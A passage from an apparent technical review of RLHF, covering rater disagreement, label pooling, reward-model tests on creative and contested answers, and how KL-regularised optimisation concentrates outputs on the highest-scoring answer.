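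Ties between answers also carry information. Suppose 60% of raters call two metaphors equally good, 25% prefer A and 15% prefer B. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives A a win rate of 55% and a score lead of 0.20. Dropping the ties raises the win rate to 62.5% and the lead to 0.51. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used rules to produce 3,600 comparisons of legal answers, and discarding the ties left 1,220. Those labels came from fixed criteria, not conflicting tastes, but dropping ties has the same effect on a reward model that learns from people.

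Other filters remove contested pairs directly. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with high disagreement, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *RightDiff* (2026) started with about 109,000 pairs, had a large language model judge each one, and kept only those where the model's choice matched the original label. This catches labelling mistakes, but it also discards the choices of people whose tastes led them to choose differently from the model. For a later training stage, the project selected pairs that were difficult for its own reward model, so it did not remove every close decision, but it still treated the original label as correct.

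Some aggregation methods keep all the votes but give more weight to certain raters. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several that estimate each rater's reliability and one consensus score for each item. They give little weight to raters whose choices look random compared with the consensus. This makes sense for careless raters, but a careful rater with unusual taste can look equally random and would then lose influence too.

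### Whether reward models recognise contested pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models score pairs of answers less decisively when raters disagree than when they agree. They obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs with four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five). They called a pair "diverging" if raters preferred different answers, excluding pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference or none. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

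The team sorted samples of these pairs by the cause of disagreement, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Aesthetic taste contributed to 14% and 22%. In one such pair, the user asked for a refried-beans recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and raters preferred different imitations. Errors in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. Random noise therefore accounts for only some of the disagreement in these datasets, although the samples were small and the researchers assigned the causes themselves.

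They then trained reward models from Llama 3 8B, using either the majority labels or every individual label. The table shows the average probability that each Bradley–Terry model assigned to the answer it scored higher. A model that captured disagreement would assign probabilities close to 50% for contested pairs.

| Human ratings of the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
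|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a preference | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters disagreed | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Raters strongly disagreed | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the models were about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, they were three or four percentage points less confident on contested pairs. Training on all the labels reduced confidence on both kinds of pair but barely helped the models tell them apart. The Bradley–Terry formula alone does not explain this, because an ideal fit would give two answers equal scores when raters split evenly between them. The models failed to predict from the text that people would disagree.

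A second test treated a small gap between two answers' scores as a sign that raters disagreed. The researchers measured how often a contested pair had a smaller gap than an agreed one, which would be 50% with random guessing. Their own Bradley–Terry models reached 44% to 49%. Two much larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, reached 49% and 40% on MultiPref, so greater size did not solve the problem. An LM judge did little better on MultiPref, picking a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones. Reward models that output a range of scores for each answer detected disagreement more often.

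This work dates from 2024, and its models are small and old by current standards. Each category in the table contains between 69 and 298 test pairs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. But later work points the same way. Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that reward-model scores match human ratings less well for answers on which raters differ. *Whose Gold?* suggests that the problem is easy to miss because a ranking of models can stay the same even when raters differ considerably on individual items. Its two pools of raters often disagreed about individual items, yet both produced the same ranking of six language models. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement changed the ranking 86% of the time.

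### The case for pooling

Pooling ratings clearly helps when a question has a correct answer and raters make independent mistakes. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of five will be right about 84% of the time. Errors that raters share, such as a typicality bias, do not average out. For a factual claim or a warning about a dangerous drug combination, agreement among careful raters is evidence that they are correct, and a dissenting vote is more likely to be a mistake. Slocum and colleagues criticise standard training for exaggerating majority preferences, but they accept that some exaggeration can help when disagreement is random, because it works like a majority vote.

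Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by average satisfaction if raters' deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and if the shape of that distribution meets a mild condition. Discarding the raters' identities then does not harm the ranking.

Other arguments for pooling do not depend on noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to intensity could let the people with the most extreme preferences control the outcome, a risk that Borda count limits. Some people would also choose a compromise because they consider it fairer. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first answer ranks higher under a standard that multiplies people's satisfaction instead of adding it.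 A developer who has to choose one default reply for unknown users could reasonably prefer the first answer too.

Pooling labels is harder to defend when raters were answering different questions. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one scorer on each set of labels and a third on both, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The scorer trained on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one on 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 25.1% for the combined scorer. Using the harmlessness scorer alone would not have solved the problem, because it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts. But combining the labels hid a conflict that a developer would want to know about, even in safety,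 where agreement between raters is supposed to be informative.

The argument from noise also fails for metaphors and stories when raters have lasting differences in taste, because there is no single correct ranking for their votes to approach. The theorem's conditions fail as well, because opinions vary more about a contested answer than about one that everyone finds acceptable. The guarantee therefore does not cover a comparison between the two, which is where pooling might put the contested answer at a disadvantage.

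## What tests of reward models show about unusual and contested answers

In theory, pooling can put contested answers at a disadvantage, and a typicality bias in the comparisons can do the same to unusual ones. The largest dataset relevant to whether actual reward models score either kind too low comes from the second half of *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang and colleagues compare automatic scores with human ratings. They conclude that reward models track human judgement less well when answers are similar in quality and when raters disagree, but their data do not show that reward models penalise such answers.

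### The Hivemind rating study

For each of 50 open-ended prompts drawn from real chatbot use, Jiang and colleagues pooled answers from many models, sorted them into 15 clusters and took one answer from each. This gave raters a wider range of answers than ordinary sampling, which would mostly have returned versions of the most common idea. Each of the 750 answers received 25 ratings from 1 to 5. In a second task, 25 people compared the two answers in each of 500 pairs and could call them similar, which gave 12,500 judgements. The rubric defined a top-rated answer as highly relevant, accurate and comprehensive, and did not mention originality.

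The team compared these ratings with three kinds of automatic score. The first was the scalar score from six reward models, all highly ranked on the RewardBench leaderboard. The second was how probable each answer was under each of 56 language models, measured by perplexity. The third came from four LM judges, made by giving two rubrics each to GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model fine-tuned for grading.

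Across all 750 answers, the reward models' scores had an average correlation of 0.33 with the average human ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.31 for the LM judges and 0.36 for the perplexity scores. The probability of the text therefore predicted the ratings slightly better than models trained to predict preferences did. As with the HelpSteer ratings, this could reflect typicality bias or a real link between probability and quality. The correlation varied widely between reward models, from 0.46 for the best, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 project, to just 0.08 for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

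(The paper's text calls these Pearson correlations, which measure how well a straight line fits, while the captions in its appendix call them Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders. The two can differ noticeably for skewed quantities such as perplexity.)

The researchers then recalculated the correlations using only the answers with the most similar average ratings. When they picked these from the whole pool, the reward models' average correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.25, depending on the selection method and the number kept. It stayed between 0.28 and 0.33 when they picked the answers within each prompt.

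For contested answers, the researchers ranked the pool by six measures of disagreement. Among the 120 most contested answers, the reward models' correlation was 0.23 to 0.36, close to the figure for the full set. Among the 30 most contested, it was near zero by three of the measures. But by a fourth, based on how many raters chose something other than the most common rating, the correlation was 0.38 and did not clearly decline at any subset size.

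Correlations were lower in the pairwise task. The six reward models' score differences had an average correlation with human preferences of about 0.20 across all 500 pairs and about 0.09 across the 300 pairs that raters considered most alike. The Tulu model's correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.17 when the team kept only the 65% of pairs with the most disagreement.

### Why a lower correlation is not a penalty

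The correlation between a reward model's scores and human ratings within a group of answers does not change if the model penalises every answer in the group equally. Suppose a reward model reproduced the human averages perfectly, except that it subtracted one point from every contested answer. Its correlation with human ratings among the contested answers would be 1, even though it scored all of them too low. A reward model that instead added random errors to its scores for contested answers would have a low correlation among them without favouring or penalising them on average.

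Correlations also fall when the range of the data narrows. Height predicts success at basketball fairly well in the general population but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. The standard formula for this effect is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full set, r′ is the expected correlation in the subset, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of human scores in the subset divided by their spread in the full set. If u is 0.5, a correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.35, and one of 0.33 falls to about 0.17. The correlation falls because the answers in the subset differ less in quality, not because the reward model has become worse at judging them.

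Choosing answers of similar quality narrows the range of ratings by design. If average ratings follow a bell curve, the middle 80% of answers have about 66% of the full spread, the middle 60% have 46%, and the middle 40% have 30%. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the formula to those figures, and the other columns show the reward-model correlations that Jiang and colleagues report.

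| Share of answers kept | Most similar within each prompt | Most similar in the whole pool | Expected from the narrower range alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.29–0.32 | 0.18–0.25 | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0.28–0.31 | 0.18–0.24 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.28–0.33 | 0.10–0.16 | 0.10 |

The bell curve is an assumption, so the match is only rough. Still, the narrower range could explain essentially all of the decline in the pooled subsets. Selecting within each prompt preserves the differences between prompts, which is probably why those correlations barely changed. The team tried several ways of choosing similar answers and found the same decline with the pooled ones, but they did not correct for range when analyzing the ratings.

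The same problem affects contested answers, though less obviously. An answer rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by equal numbers of people has the highest possible entropy, one of the team's measures of disagreement, and its average is 3. An answer that averages 4.8 can't be very contested. Selecting for disagreement therefore pulls the averages towards the middle of the scale. In the pairwise task, the most contested pairs are the ones with almost evenly split votes, so there is hardly any average preference for a reward model to predict.

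Noise in the ratings also makes these results less certain. If individual ratings of a contested answer have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of about 0.28. A different set of raters would therefore change much of the order among answers whose averages differ by only a few tenths of a point. A correlation calculated from 30 answers has a margin of error of about 0.36 either way, so the near-zero correlations for the most contested answers are compatible with no decline.

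Another reason for caution about the absolute ratings is that Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt. A correlation over 50 prompts at once can therefore count arbitrary differences between prompts as errors, unless the analyst first centres the scores. The pairwise task avoids this problem because it uses score differences between two answers to the same prompt. The lower correlations there suggest that the reward models have real trouble judging open-ended answers in general.

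Jiang and colleagues also worry, more narrowly, that reward models give widely different scores to answers people consider equally good. This is plausible and would matter during optimisation, but a correlation does not measure it either. A direct test would measure how much reward model scores vary among answers with the same average human rating.

### A test that could show a penalty

A penalty on unusual or contested answers has a direction, so the test needs one too. It could fit the reward model's scores with an equation such as

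r(x, y) = a(x) + b × quality + c × unusualness + d × disagreement + e × length

Here a(x) is a constant for each prompt, quality is the average human rating, unusualness is the answer's average surprise per token under the reference model, and disagreement is the spread of its human ratings. For two answers to the same prompt with the same average human rating and length, a negative c would mean that the less probable answer tends to score lower, and a negative d would mean that the more contested answer does. If both are near zero, the reward model is not biased against either kind of answer, though it may still be inaccurate.

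The Hivemind ratings make most of this possible already. Each answer has 25 human ratings, scores from six reward models and perplexities from 56 language models. (Those language models have mostly been through fine-tuning, so a base or SFT model would be a better guide to what is unusual before preference training.)

The main problem is noise in the quality ratings. Because people in this study rated probable answers more highly, an answer's probability helps predict some of the true quality that an average of 25 ratings misses. The equation would therefore show a small penalty on unusual answers even if the reward model were perfectly fair. Splitting the raters into two groups would show how noisy the averages are and allow a correction. The same problem affects estimates of typicality bias that use human ratings as the measure of quality.

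Nik Khah and Bahreini's study of story judges, which controlled for length, comes close to such a test for LM judges, but it did not hold human-rated quality fixed. The effects it found were small and differed between model families. Tests on creative writing offer more evidence about how reward models score good, original text, though none fits the full equation.

### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

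Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, collected stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts and vote on one another's work. They paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better. To make the votes more reliable, they required at least ten votes per story and a clear gap between the two totals. The winner also had to be the later story, so it could not have won just by being visible for longer. This produced a test set of 2,480 pairs and a separate training set of 43,827 pairs.

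A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the Reddit pairs chose the more popular story 78% of the time. A generative reward model that output only its verdict did about as well. Among the general-purpose LM judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 73%, while the small open models scored between 56% and 66%. A model that produces a single score can therefore learn a good deal about what fiction readers like, provided it is trained on comparisons of fiction.

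When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, they found that the stories those readers chose often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, and that many of the losing ones were dry or hard to follow. A reward model that heavily penalised everything unexpected would be unlikely to match such votes 78% of the time. But nobody measured how novel each story was, so the remaining 22% could still include many unusual stories that readers preferred but the reward model scored lower.

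The test provides little evidence about contested stories, because a vote total does not show how many readers disliked a story and the required gap in votes excludes pairs of stories with similar totals. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the data reflect the consensus of Reddit users, who are more likely than average to be male, educated and middle-aged.

The reward model did less well on new stories written by chatbots. The team had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 people in the United States and Britain to compare the stories that the Bradley–Terry model ranked best and worst. People chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. One would expect the reward model to succeed most easily on these pairs, because they came from the extremes of its own ranking. RLHF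 applies reward models to chatbot-written text, so the 57% figure is the more relevant one.

A high score on LitBench does not guarantee a good reward signal either. Raychev and colleagues found that creative-writing judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But when they used both kinds to train policies, the verdict-only judges produced the policy that was better at its peak in seven of eight matched settings. A larger trained judge compared the policies, so this result does not measure human taste, but it suggests that which errors a scorer makes can matter more than how many. Errors on rare but excellent stories, for example, would barely affect a scorer's benchmark accuracy. *EnGRICH* (2026) still uses LitBench to test its generative reward models, presenting every pair in both orders.

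### Creative text against competent text

WritingPreferenceBench, the collection rated by trained professionals, comes closer to testing whether scorers recognise creative answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the paper that introduced it, describes 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, all written by language models. The raters gave a 3 to creative texts, a 2 to competent but predictable ones, a 1 to formulaic ones and a 0 to fundamentally flawed ones. In English, the median score was 3 for the preferred text and 2 for the rejected one, so a typical pair sets a creative text against a competent but predictable one.

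The four scalar reward models in the test chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen LM judges averaged 53.9%, although their instructions told them to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. Three generative reward models that reasoned before their verdict did better, with an average of about 65%. (The paper's headline figure of 81.8% for this group is the best model's result in English.)

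A reward model that penalised creativity would score well below 50%, because it would regularly choose the predictable text. The average of 52.7% seems closer to no preference, but scores varied widely between models. RM-Mistral-7B chose the creative text in 62.6% of English pairs, far more often than chance would explain. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B chose it in only 46.8%, slightly below the range expected by chance with 1,200 pairs. In English fiction, these two models chose the better text 33.9% of the time.

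That last number comes closest to direct evidence of a penalty in these benchmarks, but there are reasons to treat it cautiously. The two models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which is implausible for such different models and may be a copying error. If the figures do belong to AceMath, they come from a model built to score mathematics. Some other genre results rest on very few examples. Most of the Chinese poetry percentages are consistent with a sample of 11 pairs, in which case AceMath's 18.2% means it got two right.

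*Beyond Correctness* concludes that a model may need to reason before it can judge creative quality. But when Fein and colleagues added reasoning to their generative reward model, its accuracy fell from about 78% to 72%. Training data better explain the difference between the studies. The LitBench scorers were trained on tens of thousands of story comparisons, while the scalar reward models in WritingPreferenceBench were trained mostly on other kinds of text. General-purpose judges did reasonably well on stories by people, but in both studies they were near chance on text by language models, which probably varies less in quality. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

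WritingPreferenceBench kept only pairs on which most raters agreed and whose scores differed by at least one point, so it provides little evidence about contested answers.

### What professional writers call creative

Both benchmarks compare the overall quality of texts. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated originality from other aspects of quality. They hired 26 professional writers to read passages closely and judge individual expressions. The main study used 50 passages from *New Yorker* fiction and 50 on similar subjects by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. A follow-up added ten passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The writers judged whether each expression made sense on its own, whether it fitted the context and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria, which is close to the definition of a creative answer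 as both unusual and good.

The team compared 8,618 of these judgements with scores from a writing-quality reward model. Members of the team had built this scalar model in earlier work, training it on pairs of an AI-written text and an expert's edited version. Each additional unit of reward for a passage raised the odds that a writer would call an expression in it creative by 30%, which would increase a 7% chance to about 9%. The odds that an expression fitted its context rose by 33%.

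The association is small, but it runs in the opposite direction from what a penalty on creative writing would produce. The reward model could still penalise creative writing when quality is equal. A better passage could score higher despite its unusual phrases, and the reward model may partly be detecting the work of published authors, whose expressions were about twice as likely to count as creative as those of the open models. Because the reward model gives one score to a whole passage, the comparison can't show how a particular phrase affects the score.

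The same data show why a fair scorer might still give most unusual answers low scores. The team measured how rare each expression was in the models' training text. Rarer expressions were more likely to be judged creative, but judges did not call the expression creative in about 91% of their judgements on the rarest quarter. Around a quarter of the creative expressions were less rare than average. "Even when you're here, you're not here" uses ordinary words, and a writer praised it for conveying emotional distance.

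In the human passages, rare expressions fitted their context as often as common ones, but in those by OLMo-2, an increase of one standard deviation in rarity cut the odds of fitting the context by nearly 40%. A reward model trained mostly on text by language models could therefore learn, correctly for that text, that unusual wording is more likely to fit badly. It could then score an answer too low when the unusual wording worked.

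Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 count the novel expressions in pairs of passages from two existing preference datasets. Expert writers tended to prefer the passage with more of them, and the odds rose by a factor of 1.88 for each unit of difference in the team's measure. In a sample of crowd preferences the factor was 1.24, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups compared whole passages, and GPT-5 was only moderately good at finding the expressions that people considered novel. But the results count somewhat against a strong typicality bias in creative writing.

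### Faults that can look like a penalty

A scorer can undervalue an original answer for reasons unrelated to its originality, and the best documented of these is length. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their dataset, the more popular story was also the longer one in 65% of pairs. To test the effect of skipping this step, they trained a small Bradley–Terry model on a much larger, unbalanced set of about a million pairs. Its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%, and it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Such a model would score a single striking line below a full paragraph. A length bias can therefore look like a penalty on originality if the original answers in a dataset happen to be short, or hide such a penalty if they happen to be long.

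Matching answers for length reduces the problem but may not remove it. WritingPreferenceBench excluded pairs with large differences in length, but the lengths of its preferred English texts still varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones. The signed test therefore needs a term for length even when a dataset is described as controlling for it.

Self-praise is a separate problem from self-preference. A story might come with a closing note that calls it haunting and daringly original, and a scorer that treats the note as evidence of quality would reward the claim instead of the writing. Such a scorer would rank a conventional story with this kind of note above a plain story with a new idea. None of the three creative-writing studies isolates the effect of self-praise. A simple check would be to score the same stories with and without the note.

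A rubric can also disadvantage original answers even if it doesn't penalize originality. *Creative Priming* (2026) trains a model to write primers, short texts meant to make another model's answers more creative and varied, and uses an LM judge to score them. When the judge only deducted points for faults, the resulting primers were clean and safe and scored well for quality, but did little to diversify the answers. Training with a judge that averaged scores over several positive criteria produced better results on every measure of creativity. The difference between the two judges largely disappeared when the training added a separate reward for deviating from the usual.

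This experiment uses primers rather than finished answers, and it does not compare rewards for novel and ordinary text of equal human-rated quality. It does show how a policy can become cautious even when no term in the reward penalizes novelty. If a scorer only subtracts points, originality cannot raise an answer's score, but it creates more opportunities for faults.

### Which answers scorers undervalue

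The clearest evidence concerns creative answers, and it applies to general-purpose scalar reward models and to LM judges without special training. On WritingPreferenceBench, experts ranked creative texts above predictable ones. Most of these scorers barely favored the creative texts, though with one doubtful exception they did not rank them lower. Reward models trained on comparisons of writing do give credit for at least some creative qualities, so the use of a single score does not explain the problem.

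Scorers agree less with average human ratings on contested answers. It is unknown how much of this is due to anything other than the narrower range of those ratings, or whether scorers rate contested answers too high or too low. Only theory and simulation have shown that pooling raters' judgments can rank contested answers too low. The evidence is weakest for unusual answers, because no test here compares reward with an answer's probability while holding human-rated quality fixed, and Nik Khah and Bahreini's small LM judges gave mixed results.

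A reward model can still do harm by scoring a better answer no higher than a worse one. If the weaver is a better metaphor than the river but the two get the same score, even an ideal policy will still produce the weaver as rarely, relative to the river, as the reference model did.

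## How optimisation turns small score differences into near-identical answers

If the weaver scores even slightly above or below the river, an ideal policy no longer keeps the reference model's ratio between them. Dividing the exact solution for answer A by the solution for answer B cancels Z(x) and leaves

π(A | x) / π(B | x) = (π₀(A | x) / π₀(B | x)) × exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β)

Optimisation therefore multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by exp(score gap/β). Because the gap is in the exponent, even a small one can make a very large difference in probability when β is small. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give the example of a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a β value they describe as commonly used. If the reference model assigns the two answers equal probability, the policy makes the higher-scoring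 one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

The effect depends only on the size of the score gap relative to β. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the same β can restrain optimisation strongly with one reward model and weakly with another.

### The safe answer takes over

In the earlier example with four metaphors and three groups of raters, the safe metaphor S scored ln 2 (about 0.69) above X, Y and Z, although no group ranked it first. If the reference model produces all four equally often, the optimised model produces S exp(ln 2/β) = 2^(1/β) times as often as each of the others.

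| β | S's probability relative to each rival | Share of S | Share of each rival | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 40% | 20% | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 57% | 14% | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 91% | 3% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 1.0 |

In every row, two thirds of raters prefer S to any given rival. At β = 0.1, the top of the usual range, that majority is enough to make S 997 of every 1,000 outputs.

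Optimisation amplifies whichever answer the reward model scores highest, even if that answer was rare beforehand. If the reference model produced S only 1% of the time and each rival 33% of the time, S would still reach 91% at β = 0.1.

GX-Chen and colleagues calculate the KL penalty weight, β, at which a rarer but higher-scoring answer becomes as likely as a common one. It equals the score gap divided by the difference between the two log-probabilities under the reference model. In one of their simulations, the better answer had a reward of 1 against 0.75 but was almost seven times rarer, so the two answers would be equally likely at a β of about 0.13. The optimised policy was more likely to give the common answer at β = 0.15 and the better one at β = 0.10. A weak KL penalty therefore reduces variety, but it also makes a creative answer more likely if the reward model scores it higher.

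### From a majority to near-total dominance

Slocum and colleagues express the same amplification in votes instead of scores. Suppose there are only two answers and a share p of raters prefers the first. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce that share exactly, so exp(r) is proportional to p for the first answer and to 1 − p for the second. Putting this into the exact solution gives their proposition:

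π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × p(y)^(1/β)

Here p(y) is the share of raters who prefer answer y, and ∝ means "proportional to". At β = 1, two answers that are equally likely under the reference model appear in proportion to their votes. At β = 0.1, the formula raises each vote share to the tenth power, so an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. The team interprets this using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. A policy that matched the votes would be a form of proportional representation, but the usual values of β produce something much closer to winner-takes-all.

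Slocum and colleagues argue that this also removes harmless variety. They expect the policy to choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even when people barely care which appears and it should use both. The size of this effect depends on β and on how evenly preferences are split. With a 51% to 49% preference, the policy uses the preferred word 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01. With a 55% to 45% preference, it uses that word 88% of the time at β = 0.1. If preferences are exactly tied and the words were equally common to begin with, the policy keeps using them equally.

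For more than two answers, the proposition requires the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry. Under this model, the chance that a rater likes an answer best is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on reducing income inequality in which four policies receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of first choices. If Plackett–Luce holds and the reference model is neutral, the leading policy accounts for about 99.996% of outputs at β = 0.1.

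The four metaphors violate that assumption because S wins every head-to-head contest but is nobody's first choice. A policy that represented first choices proportionally would never produce S, but the general formula, applied to S's score, gives it 99.7%. With several candidates, the dominant answer can therefore be a compromise rather than the majority's favourite.

### A target that is already concentrated

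These shares are what perfect training would produce, so better optimisation would not restore the lost variety. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a policy falls short of the objective's best possible value by β times its KL divergence from the exact solution. Maximising the penalised reward therefore amounts to matching a target distribution, which is GX-Chen and colleagues' main point. With a weak penalty and unequal rewards, the target itself puts almost all its probability on the highest-scoring answers.

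Many researchers instead attribute the collapse to the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers and penalises text that is improbable under the target, so the policy can do well by covering only one of the target's peaks. Forward KL averages over the target's answers and penalises the policy for missing any of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) identifies reverse KL as the cause of collapse and tries to approximate forward KL.

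GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the difference matters mainly when the policy is too simple to match the target. A single bell curve cannot match two separate peaks, so it either settles on one or spreads across both. A flexible policy can reproduce both peaks under either version. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* supports this with an example in which a suitable reward makes the standard objective's exact solution a mixture with two peaks. But if the target has only one tall peak, matching it more closely will not add variety.

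Developers can also reverse the direction of the penalty that ties the policy to the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the solution then becomes

π(y | x) = β × π₀(y | x) / (Λ − r(x, y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. This formula has no exponential, so it concentrates less sharply. In the four-metaphor example, it gives S about 90% of the outputs at β = 0.1, compared with 99.7% under the usual penalty, and about 99% at β = 0.01. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the forward penalty worked less well for training on mathematics and suggests that it kept entropy higher than was useful. The direction does make a difference, but with a small β both versions still lead to one dominant answer.

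When two answers earn equal rewards, optimisation avoids this amplification but adds no variety. The ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, at any β and with either direction of the penalty. Equal rewards are common when rewards are verifiable, because every correct answer earns 1. *SAGE* (2026) makes the same point about mathematical reasoning, where a rare but valid method can earn the full reward and still remain rare.

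### How the reference model adds its own bias

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even a perfect reward model does not guarantee preference matching, in which the policy produces answers in the proportions that the scores imply. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges and the reward model records this exactly. If the reference model recommends apples 80% of the time, then even at β = 1 the policy recommends them about 90% of the time, because the solution multiplies each fruit's share of the preferences by its share of the reference model's recommendations (0.7 × 0.8 for apples and 0.3 × 0.2 for oranges) and then rescales.

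At smaller β, the amplification of the scores usually matters more than this inherited bias. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the policy. They show that replacing KL with other divergences from a broad family does not remove the bias.

Xiao and colleagues, like Slocum and colleagues, attribute the problem to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty would make the problem worse. As Xiao and colleagues point out, without any penalty, the answer preferred by a 51% majority would make up all the outputs. The penalty preserves some variety, but its usual strength is too low to keep the outputs close to the votes, and it also pulls them towards the reference model's proportions.

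### Collapse among equally rewarded answers

GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward. Under the exact solution, training should have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Instead, all but one of the standard runs collapsed to a single number, across several random starts and values of β. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured.

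The identity for the objective suggests why the penalty did not prevent this. If the target were 80% ones and 20% twos, the best policy would still produce both numbers. But always answering 1 would lower the objective by only β × ln(1/0.8), or about 0.002 at β = 0.01, which is tiny compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

A weak restraint doesn't explain why policies drift in the first place. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in the way policies learn from average reward. For plain gradient ascent without a KL penalty, in an idealised model where the policy simply chooses among outcomes, they prove that

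rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here pᵢ is the current probability of outcome i, and aᵢ is its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The formula multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability, so a common outcome gains probability faster than a rare one with the same reward.

Suppose the policy produces a river metaphor with probability 0.5, an equally good weaver metaphor with probability 0.3 and nonsense with probability 0.2. The metaphors receive a reward of 1 and the nonsense receives 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both metaphors have an advantage of 0.2. The update multiplies each advantage by the answer's probability, which gives 0.10 for the river and 0.06 for the weaver, so the river's lead grows even though the two are equally good.

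The equation in Sinha and colleagues' paper supports a more limited claim than their conclusion that collapse is inevitable even among equal rewards. As the nonsense disappears, the average reward approaches 1 and the drift slows. If all the outputs have exactly the same reward from the start, every advantage is zero and the equation predicts no drift. In practice, a policy nearly always produces some worse answers during training, and random variation in sampling can also lead it to favour some answers over others.

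Sinha and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares each output with others from the same batch, put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus. They accept that a KL penalty opposes this drift but argue that it needs careful tuning. Their analysis identifies training itself as a further source of narrowing, even when the target does not call for it.

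### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

One objection is that a KL penalty makes collapse impossible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) makes a similar argument about a system that trains one model to write faulty reasoning steps and another to detect them. It concludes that neither model can collapse onto a few actions, because a KL penalty and an entropy bonus together keep some probability on every possible action.

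The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so the exact solution gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could produce. But variety can still collapse. In the 80–20 example at β = 0.1, the minority's answer appears about once in a million outputs. Someone who collected 50 answers, as Jiang and colleagues did for each model, would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing it. In the four-metaphor example at β = 0.01, X, Y and Z together have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰, so even a billion billion billion answers would probably include none of them.

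Such a small probability also makes the metaphor unlikely to be reinforced during training. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from the answers it samples, so it can't be rewarded for a metaphor it never produces. Further training could still make the metaphor more likely, for example by supplying it in an example answer.

### Why real policies are less extreme

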